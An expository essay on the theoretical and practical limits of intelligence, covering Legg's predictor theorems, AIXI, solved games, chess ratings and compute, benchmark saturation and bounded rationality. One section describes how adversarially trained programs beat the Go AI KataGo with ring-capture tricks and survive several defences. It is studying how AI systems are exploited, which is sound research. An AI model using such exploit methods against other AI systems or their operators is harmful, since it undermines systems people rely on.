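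To defeat any given predictor, run it on the digits so far, see which digit it predicts next, and write down the other one. Then do the same again. Take a predictor that chooses whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie:

1. There are no digits yet, so it predicts 0. Write 1.
2. The sequence is 1, so it predicts 1. Write 0.
3. The sequence is 10, a tie, so it predicts 0. Write 1.
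4. The sequence is 101, so it predicts 1. Write 0.

The sequence is now 1010, and it will keep alternating forever. The predictor is wrong every time, even though the pattern is very simple.

Making the predictor random doesn't help much. A program can estimate the probability of each prediction and write down the digit the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

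We can repair the predictor by making it predict 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on until the data break the pattern, and then use the old rule. The new version learns the alternating sequence as well as every sequence that the old one learned, and it never makes more than one extra mistake. But the same recipe defeats the new version with a sequence that begins 0110. This kind of repair works on any computable predictor, so each has a successor that learns strictly more, and none is the maximum.

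### Why powerful predictors must be complex

The sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. A program can produce it by running a copy of the predictor and swapping each answer. If the extra instructions take c bits, then

K(defeating sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c.

Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity above n, so the predictor's complexity must be more than n − c. If n is 10,000 bits and c is 100, its complexity must exceed 9,900 bits.

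Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence of a million random digits followed only by zeros. The theorem shows only that no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high complexity.

Legg also showed that a predictor of little more than n bits is enough. Among all programs of up to n bits, some number h will print digits for ever. A predictor that has h built in can run all the programs side by side, wait until h of them have printed enough digits, and follow one that matches the data. Writing down h takes only slightly more than n bits. Finding h is harder, because no general method can identify the programs that print for ever.

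The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes one short program that learns any sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. But to make a prediction after 100 digits, the program has to run every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. That is about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total, which would take Lloyd's ultimate laptop about 380 years.

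A fast predictor is easier to defeat, because anyone with a copy needs little extra computation to work out its prediction and do the opposite. This matters in games, markets and wars, where opponents may study each other's methods, but much less for something like the tides, which don't change in response to a forecast.

### Where Gödel's theorem comes in

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a program can check its proofs, some true statements cannot be proved in it. Legg used a similar argument to show that people cannot prove how good very powerful predictors are.

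A program could search through every possible proof until it found one showing that some predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, and then print that predictor. The program can be short, since it contains only the rules of proof, some instructions and the number n, which takes about 20 bits if n is a million. But a predictor that learns all those sequences must have a complexity of about n or more, and a short program cannot print anything that complex. So if n is large enough, the search never succeeds. Infinitely many predictors learn all sequences up to that complexity, but nobody can prove that any particular one does. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible once n is on the order of 1,000 bits.

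He concludes that people cannot discover very powerful predictors through mathematics, and that work on them must become mainly experimental. Someone could still build such a predictor and watch it succeed, but could never prove that it would learn every sequence up to that level.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose instead used Gödel's work to argue that the human mind is not a computer. If they are right, Legg's theorems might not apply to people. Hutter replies that they treat minds as infallible deduction machines, which neither people nor learning machines are. If a program could simulate a brain, for every person there is a sequence they would predict no better than chance.

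### How the programming language can ruin AIXI

For Solomonoff's predictor, the choice of programming language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the language was simple. Leike and Hutter later showed that for AIXI, the harm from a bad choice has no similar limit.

They start with any computable way of behaving, however foolish, such as doing nothing. They design a language in which a very short program describes a world that seems normal while the agent behaves that way, but gives it no further reward once it does anything else. If AIXI initially gives this world about 99% of the weight, it expects at most about 1% of the maximum reward from any other action, so it keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more reward from that. It never finds out that other actions wouldn't end its rewards,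 because while it does nothing, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world.

Leike and Hutter get versions of AIXI that score as close to the bottom of the original scale as they like by choosing a bad enough behaviour to enforce. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible in some language.

The obvious solution, allowing only "natural" languages for writing programs, needs a satisfactory definition of "natural", which nobody has found. Requiring a short translator to some standard language makes the result depend on the choice of standard. Removing the weights altogether doesn't help either, because for any agent, one can design an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. So no agent can beat another somewhere without losing to it elsewhere.

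Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that tried more things would discover that the threat was empty. One modified agent, BayesExp, approaches the best possible performance on average in every computable environment, whatever the language. But to do this it tries actions that it predicts are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, because no agent could do better from inside the trap.

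Hutter's claim that Υ has an upper limit holds in every language, but his claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent holds only if AIXI and Υ use the same language.

### Learning in a random world

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, imply that if every possible world is equally likely, no method of learning is better than any other on average. For example, there are 16 sequences of four binary digits. Whatever the first three digits are, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1, so any rule for predicting the last digit is right for exactly 8 of the 16. The same is true of each earlier digit, so every predictor averages two correct answers out of four.

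The usual reply is that the world isn't a uniform random draw. Fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of a given length has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the sequence, so someone in a world drawn at random would almost certainly see noise, with no regular sunrises and no laws of physics. Legg and Hutter also have a mathematical reason for weighting environments unequally. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all get the same positive share of the total weight.

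This reply justifies giving more weight to worlds with patterns, but it doesn't show that the weights should be 2^(−K). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor. Any ranking of general learners has to assume something about which worlds are likely, and Occam's razor is a reasonable assumption.

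### An agent outside its own world

AIXI acts on its environment and observes it but is not part of it. This causes a problem when two AIXIs meet. Each considers only computable environments, but an environment that contains an AIXI is not computable, so neither one's hypotheses include the true environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two agents' predictions of each other may then never become accurate, however long they interact.

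Adding the missing hypothesis isn't enough. If Alice adds Bob's strategy to the possibilities she considers, her best strategy may change. Bob then has to add her new strategy to his possibilities, which may change his best strategy, and so on. The solution is a set of hypotheses that already includes the best agents that use it. Earlier researchers constructed one with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

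Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can use its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect, even against an exact copy of oneself. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates and gets a higher reward. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way, so they also disagree about what an ideal embedded agent would do.

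In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter proposed a similar agent that uses an ordinary Solomonoff predictor to predict its actions and observations jointly. The agent's own behaviour is not among its hypotheses, and it fails to learn from some sequences that no program can compute. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with a predictor that can reason consistently about worlds whose inhabitants also use it. They prove that such a predictor exists, but Legg's theorem implies that no computer can run it, because it learns every computable world.

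## Checkers, chess, Go and AI tests: scales that have a top

No computer can run AIXI, but an ordinary computer can play some games, such as checkers, as well as any mind possibly could. Chess also has a best way to play, but nobody has found it. In Go, programs that beat every human champion still lose to tricks that wouldn't fool an amateur.

### Working backwards from the end

Two players take turns removing one or two coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. The best strategy can be found by working backward from the end. With one or two coins left, the player to move takes them and wins. With three, any move leaves one or two, so the player to move loses to a careful opponent. With four or five, the player to move can leave three and win. With six, any move leaves four or five, so the player to move loses again. The pattern repeats, and the player to move loses to a careful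 opponent exactly when the number of coins is a multiple of three. The best first move from a pile of 20 is therefore to take two, leaving 18, and no mind could find a better one.

The same method works for any two-player game that must end and has no dice or hidden cards. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position. It is a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. Otherwise it is a draw. Someone who works back to the start this way knows how the game ends under perfect play and how to play it perfectly. So every such game has a best strategy, though the game may have too many positions for anyone to work through.

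### How computers solved checkers and perhaps Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. After a computation that began in 1989, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program cannot lose, whichever side it plays.

They worked from both ends of the game. Working backwards from the end, they listed all 120 positions with one piece on the board and recorded who wins each. Then they did the same for the 6,972 positions with two pieces, and continued up to ten pieces, which produced a table of 39 trillion positions. The tables for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute in the 1990s and one month in 2001.

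Other programs searched forwards from the opening moves until each line of play reached the table. They could ignore most positions, because proving that a player can avoid losing means checking every move the opponent might make but finding only one good reply to each. In the best case, this cuts the number of positions to search to roughly its square root, so a million become about a thousand. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game.

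A machine has therefore reached the maximum in checkers, which is perfect play. The best human may not have been far below it. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He made losing mistakes, but his opponents, who were also human, may have missed some of them.

In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claims the same result for Othello, a much larger game with around 10²⁸ positions. He picked 2,587 early positions whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. He then confirmed the predictions by solving about 1.5 billion positions from later in the game, which meant searching 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, but he published his code and results so others can check them. He concedes that computing errors are possible but considers it very unlikely that one would change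 the result.

Even a solved game has a clear maximum only for the goal of securing the best result against a perfect opponent. Takizawa's program never loses, but he doesn't guarantee that it will take advantage of an opponent's blunder, and the checkers proof doesn't guarantee this either. Two players who never lose could differ greatly in how often they beat beginners, and which of them does better depends on the mistakes those beginners make.

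### The unknown top of chess

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions and expect it to remain unsolved for a long time. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, but nobody has proved it.

Hutter imagines a world in which chess is the only activity. Intelligence there has a maximum, because a player who could search every line to the end would play perfectly. In practice, players only get closer to that maximum. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, far more than Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations for the observable universe. Anyone can also invent a game that is harder than Go.

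Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the formula in general use today predicts that A will score an average of

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts 1/2. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 means 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. A club player typically has about 1,500 points.

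Solving the same formula for the rating gap between two players gives 400 log₁₀(E/(1 − E)). This is a logarithm of odds, so the scale itself has no upper limit. In chess, however, draws create one, because a perfect player's rating is finite if any player in the pool can sometimes draw against it. For example, if a strong program draws one game in ten against a perfect player and loses the rest, it scores 5%, which puts the perfect player only 512 points above it.

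Draws also narrow the rating gaps between players near the top. If A wins 10 games out of 100 against B and draws the other 90, A scores 55% and leads by 35 rating points. If A wins 2 and draws 98, the lead shrinks to 7 points, although B wins no games in either case.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compare the program Stockfish 13, rated 3,547, with the human record of 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. Taken literally, the 665-point gap means that Carlsen at his peak would score about 2% against Stockfish. But programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs. As *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) explains, a rating has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it, so 1,800 points in one pool need not equal 1,800 in another. The best programs clearly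 beat the best humans, but the exact margin is uncertain.

### What a doubling of computation buys

A chess program looks ahead by examining possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Each extra move of depth multiplies the number of positions to examine, so the computation needed grows exponentially with depth. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) gives a gain of about 200 Elo points for each additional move by one player that a program looks ahead. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produced roughly steady growth in ratings.

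Thompson and colleagues collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. In Go, it was associated with 246 more. They attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power. That share is probably too high, because programming methods improved over the same decades and this kind of comparison can't easily separate the two effects. They themselves cite an estimate that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion.

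Giving the same program more time avoids this problem. In October 2021, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* pitted programs against copies of themselves that had twice as long to think. The times below are averages per move.

| Program | Approximate rating | Gain from 1 to 2 seconds | Gain from 8 to 16 seconds | Draws, 8 v 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 112 | 44% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 64 | 69% |
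| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 54 | 76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 24 | 89% |

Stronger programs gained less from a doubling, and most programs gained less with each further doubling. A newer program follows the same pattern. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points, or about 41 per doubling.

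These programs may be close to perfect play, but there are two other possible explanations. Draws compress the scale, so the same reduction in mistakes adds fewer points. A program's way of judging positions may also have flaws that a longer search doesn't fix, in which case the limit comes from the program's design rather than from chess. Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5 were almost equally strong at one second per move, but with 16 times as much thinking time, Dragon gained 281 points and Stockfish gained 122.

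The figures also don't show how high the top is. If Stockfish 14's gain shrank by 15% with each further doubling, all future doublings together would add about 136 points to its rating at 16 seconds. If the gains shrank more slowly, the total could be several times as large. The four measured gains were 38, 35, 15 and 24 points, which are too few and too irregular to show how fast the gains shrink.

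### Would self-improvement be as slow as chess?

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess against Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he noted that computer chess ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the programs both grew exponentially. Perhaps designing better machines is like that too. If so, a machine's speed at improving its successors would grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence:

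dI/dT ∝ log I.

Intelligence would then grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth. It would grow this slowly because design speed rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. If intelligence rose from 1,000 to 1,000,000 on some scale, its logarithm would only double, so a machine a thousand times as intelligent would design its successors only twice as fast.

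Felten finds this plausible but says that nobody can know whether machine design resembles chess. He concludes that Good was wrong to call an intelligence explosion "unquestionable", and that those who predict one have to explain why the returns would be better than in chess.

The predicted growth rate depends on the choice of scale, though. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but Elo is a logarithm of odds. On the odds scale, the 242-point gain from ten times the computing power multiplies the odds of winning a point by about four, so the odds grow as (computing power)^0.6. If design speed grew in the same way with intelligence, intelligence would grow roughly as T^2.5, which is much faster than T log T but still slower than exponential growth. So the chess data count against an explosion on either scale, provided that machine design gives returns like those in chess. That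 assumption is weak, because chess has fixed rules and a limit to how well it can be played, and a better chess player doesn't make the next computer cheaper or faster, whereas a better machine designer might.

Another reply concerns consequences, and builds on Hutter's point that a minute advantage might decide who survives. Suppose chess player A wins 2% of games against B and draws the rest, a lead of just 7 Elo points. Over a match of 100 games, A has an 87% chance of winning at least one game, and therefore the match. If A wins 10% of games, the chance is above 99.99%. Slow progress near the top of a scale could therefore still decide who controls something valuable, if the contest is long enough or the winner takes the whole prize. This doesn't answer Felten's claim about speed, because it doesn't make self-improvement any faster.

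### Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple tricks

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history. A later program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, which is freely available, is even stronger.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from them, and it could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

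The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million steps, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

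Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Amateurs lose to professionals, professionals lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the attacker. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle, because they would have to place the attacker both below and above KataGo.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

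KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games against the improved version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions and a more thorough defence, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds.

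| KataGo's defence | Attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | New trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
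| Nine rounds against attackers | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The rows use different amounts of search, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but attackers could still beat it. The newly trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power its opponent had used. Ring attacks also beat a professional-level program that Tseng and colleagues built with a different kind of neural network.

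These blunders show that KataGo is far from perfect play in at least some positions, even though it is well above human champions in normal games. Average results against ordinary opponents can hide such weaknesses, because those opponents don't look for them. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Even then, nobody would know how far it was from perfect play.

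### Why AI test scores flatten

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0% to 100%. A benchmark score that keeps rising must flatten as it nears 100%, whether or not the ability it measures does. This is a problem for Arle's 2025 argument that benchmark scores show intelligence nearing an asymptote, a limit it approaches but never reaches.

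Suppose a system's odds of answering a typical question correctly grow tenfold every year. Starting from odds of 1 to 100, its score in successive years is 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The score rises 41 percentage points in the fourth year but only 8 in the fifth, although the odds grow tenfold both times. Someone who looked only at the final years would think progress was ending.

A real limit on ability would also make scores level off, so the thesis could still be true. Better evidence would be a score that stayed well below 100%, on questions known to have correct answers, even as developers added computing power and tried new methods. Researchers would still have to check the questions, because mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect solver below 100%.

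Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, did not get stuck in this way. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025, and 97.6% in September 2026 for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The first score is from the original set of 50 problems and the second is from a corrected set of 43, which replaced it after Epoch AI found errors in many FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI, 2026). This makes the comparison inexact, but corrections alone are unlikely to explain so large a rise. The model later solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

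One way to avoid saturation is to combine tests of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of each test together with the ability of each AI model, much as Elo ratings estimate the strength of all players from their results against one another. When models reach the top of an easy test, harder ones can still separate them, so the index has no fixed top. Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, and a later Epoch AI analysis with data up to September 2026 gives 14. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

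This is good evidence that scores on individual tests flattened because of the tests, but it isn't evidence that ability has no limit. The index covers only tasks that people have turned into tests, so it couldn't measure further improvement in a model that solved all of them. Its units also depend on the statistical method, so equal increases on the index may not reflect equal increases in what a system can achieve.

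A steady rise over a few years can't rule out a limit either. Suppose the index had a limit 1,000 points above its present level and closed 1.5% of the remaining gap each year. It would gain 15.0 points in the first year, 14.8 in the second and 14.6 in the third. Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly rate differ from one another by more than these gains do.

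## A reasoner with limited time and information

Computers took 18 years to solve checkers, and no amount of time would be enough to run AIXI. Most decisions have to be made sooner. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope choosing which way to run from a predator. If the antelope compared every route first, it would probably be eaten before it finished. A real mind has to choose as well as it can with the time, memory and facts it has.

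### Settling for good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) criticised the "economic man" of traditional economics, who knows almost everything relevant to a decision, can rank every outcome, and can calculate which option leads to the best outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations in any complicated choice. His alternative became the theory of bounded rationality.

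His main idea, which he called satisficing, was that people look for an option that is good enough and stop when they find one. One of his examples is selling a house. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be anywhere from $100,000 to $200,000, and the seller must accept or refuse it at once. She can find the best plan by working backwards. On the last day she has to take whatever comes, which averages $150,000, so on the second day she should accept anything above that. This makes her expected price $162,500 if she reaches the second day, so on the first day she should accept only offers above that amount. The plan gives her an expected price of about $169,500. A seller who takes the first offer above $150,000, or whatever comes on the last day, can expect $168,750, which is less than half a percent lower.

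The best plan also requires knowing the probability of every offer on every future day, and Simon points out that real sellers don't have this information. They start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

Simon tried a similar shortcut on two chess positions. The next eight moves by each player could be played in about 10²⁴ ways, but by looking only for a line that clearly won, he had to examine fewer than 100. He noted that this works only if enough of the winning positions are easy to recognise. He also acknowledged that people's shortcuts may not be the best ones their brains are capable of.

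### Why ideal reasoning is out of reach

In exact Bayesian inference, an ideal reasoner would give a probability to every possible combination of facts and revise them all by the rules of probability as evidence came in. The full table of probabilities has 1,024 entries for 10 yes-or-no facts, about 10¹⁵ for 50, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. By Lloyd's estimate, that last number is more than the number of bits that all the matter in the observable universe could store. Nobody could fill in such a table from experience either, because, as *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* points out, an agent that kept every detail of what it saw would almost never see the same situation twice.

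A Bayesian network saves space by recording only which facts depend directly on which others. Suppose the 300 facts are whether it rains on each of 300 days, and each day's weather depends directly only on the day before. The network then needs 599 numbers, and a person could work out the chance of rain on the last day in 299 short steps.

Other networks are just as easy to write down but much harder to calculate with. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that this is because a network can contain a logic puzzle. Suppose a host tosses a coin for each of three possible guests, Ann, Bob and Carl, and invites those whose coins land heads. The list must include at least one of them, must include Carl if it includes Ann, and can't include both Bob and Carl. Three of the eight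 possible lists obey all the rules, so the probability of a valid list is 3/8. Even with hundreds of guests and rules, the probability is above zero exactly when a valid list exists, so any program that calculates the probability also determines whether all the rules can be obeyed at once.

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, as the host can check a guest list against the rules. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a method for solving it quickly would let us solve every problem in NP quickly.

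In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is NP-hard too. According to *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of an AI textbook, this is true even if the estimate is allowed to be off by any fixed amount below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. So unless every problem in NP has a fast method, no fast method is guaranteed to do noticeably better in every network.

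### What NP-hardness leaves open

Most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't show that any particular problem is hard, or that typical ones are. It also doesn't give either brains or computers an advantage over the other.

Dagum and Luby themselves found an important exception in 1997. If a network has no probabilities very close to 0 or 1, a random sampling method can estimate its probabilities efficiently. Huggins concludes that near-certainty causes the difficulty. The network can contain a puzzle because the host's rules leave nothing to chance once the coins have landed.

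The exception doesn't cover finding the most probable explanation of all the evidence. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi showed in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding even an approximate answer remains NP-hard when none of the probabilities are extreme. A doctor may therefore find it easier to estimate how likely a patient is to have flu than to find the combination of illnesses that best explains all the symptoms.

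The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) that because brains have limited resources, people can only have mental abilities that don't require an unrealistic amount of computation. Given the results above, a theory in which people do exact Bayesian inference on any set of beliefs must therefore be wrong or apply only to some sets of beliefs.

A common reply is that real problems have structure that makes them easier. For example, working out what someone is trying to do is hard in general if they may have many goals at once, but it becomes manageable if one combination of goals is much more probable than the rest. Van Rooij's version of the thesis allows for this, because she thinks it is too strict to require that solving time grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size. She would let it grow much faster with some feature of the problem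 that stays small in practice. If 300 facts interact in complicated ways only through 10 of them, a method that uses this structure might take 2¹⁰ × 300 steps (about 307,000), while one that goes through the full table takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

So the thesis and the reply are compatible. If the experts are right about NP, no realistic mind can handle every inference problem, but a mind might still handle nearly all the ones it meets.

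### The best program for a given machine

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian wanted a standard of rationality that a real machine could meet. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. Calculating the best way to spend its thinking time doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation takes time as well. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore asked which program is best, instead of which move is best. A program l is bounded-optimal if it maximises

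V(l, M, E)

among all the programs that machine M can run. V is the program's expected score when it runs on M in the environments E.

A best program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. Russell and Subramanian take a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 67,108,864 bits. It can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Each program has an expected score under a fixed scoring rule, and because the number of programs is finite, at least one has the highest score. Unlike AIXI, that program can run on the machine.

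The same argument applies to Lloyd's ultimate laptop, whose memory is also finite. The argument is consistent with Legg's proof that every computable predictor has a better successor, because a series of ever better predictors must eventually include one too long for the machine's memory.

But the proof doesn't show how high the maximum is, since it applies equally well to a pocket calculator. The best chess program for the 8-megabyte computer might be slightly better than existing ones or far better, and nobody can test every possible program to find out. A bigger machine that can run all the same programs at the same speed has a maximum at least as high. As machines grow, their maximums might rise forever or level off, and the proof is consistent with either.

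Russell and Subramanian find the best program in some simple cases, such as a machine that sorts letters. Suppose it has three ways to read an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish before the next letter arrives. If the next letter is certain to arrive in exactly 8 seconds, the machine should use the slowest, most accurate method. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, that method finishes in time only 30% of the time and earns an average of 0.21. The 5-second method finishes in time half the time and earns 0.25, and no sequence of the three methods does better, so the best program does not always include the most accurate method.

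Limits on memory can even help a group. If two ideal reasoners play the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, they defect every time. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the players can settle into almost complete cooperation, and both earn more than two ideal reasoners.

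### What each bit of information buys

Another approach measures a reasoner's limits in bits. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed treating a person's attention as a Shannon channel with limited capacity, so people have to choose what to notice. Economists call this rational inattention.

Ortega and Braun apply a similar idea to choices. A reasoner starts with some probability p₀(a) of choosing each option a, perhaps from habit, and uses information about the options' values U(a) to change those probabilities. Information has a cost, and the reasoner maximises the expected value of the choice minus that cost. The result is

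p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βU(a)),

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β describes how cheap information is. At β = 0 the reasoner follows habit, and as β rises without limit, the reasoner always picks the best option. Each bit costs ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β, in the same units as the value of the options.

Suppose there are two options, worth 1 and 0, and the reasoner is initially equally likely to choose either. The expected value then equals the chance of choosing the better option.

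| β | Expected value | Bits used | Value per extra bit since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

At β = 2 the reasoner uses 0.47 bits of information and has an expected value of 0.88. Using 0.87 bits instead would raise the expected value by 0.10 but add 0.14 to the penalty for information, which outweighs the gain. At β = 4 the penalty for the same extra information is half as large, so using it is worthwhile.

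Ortega and Braun explain the falling return by comparing it to a search. If balls numbered 1 to 10 are drawn from an urn with equal probability, and each is put back, the highest number seen averages 5.5 after one draw, 7.15 after two, 8.79 after five and 9.51 after ten. The second draw adds 1.65, while the last five together add only 0.72, because by then a new ball rarely beats the highest so far. In their own example, where high numbers are rarer and each draw reduces the payoff by 0.02, the best plan is to stop after about 35 draws. They show that β plays the same role as the number of draws.

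The return doesn't fall on every kind of task, though. A long proof, for example, may require getting 20 such choices right in a row. The chance of doing so is 8% at 0.47 bits per choice and 70% at 0.87 bits.

Bits also don't measure how long it takes to work something out. Perfect play in chess leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so the answer contains at most 1.58 bits of information. Yet no computer can work it out in a reasonable time. Ortega and Braun leave the connection between their costs and a program's time and memory to future work.

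### Does complexity rule out great intelligence?

Some writers have used computational complexity to argue that no machine could become vastly more capable than people. The writer Gwern collects and answers their arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold, for example, argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need not worry about losing their jobs. Gwern replies that chess and Go are also computationally hard, and machines already play both better than people.

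The author Ramez Naam made a more specific argument against a sudden intelligence explosion. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the machine could copy itself to produce an equally intelligent successor.

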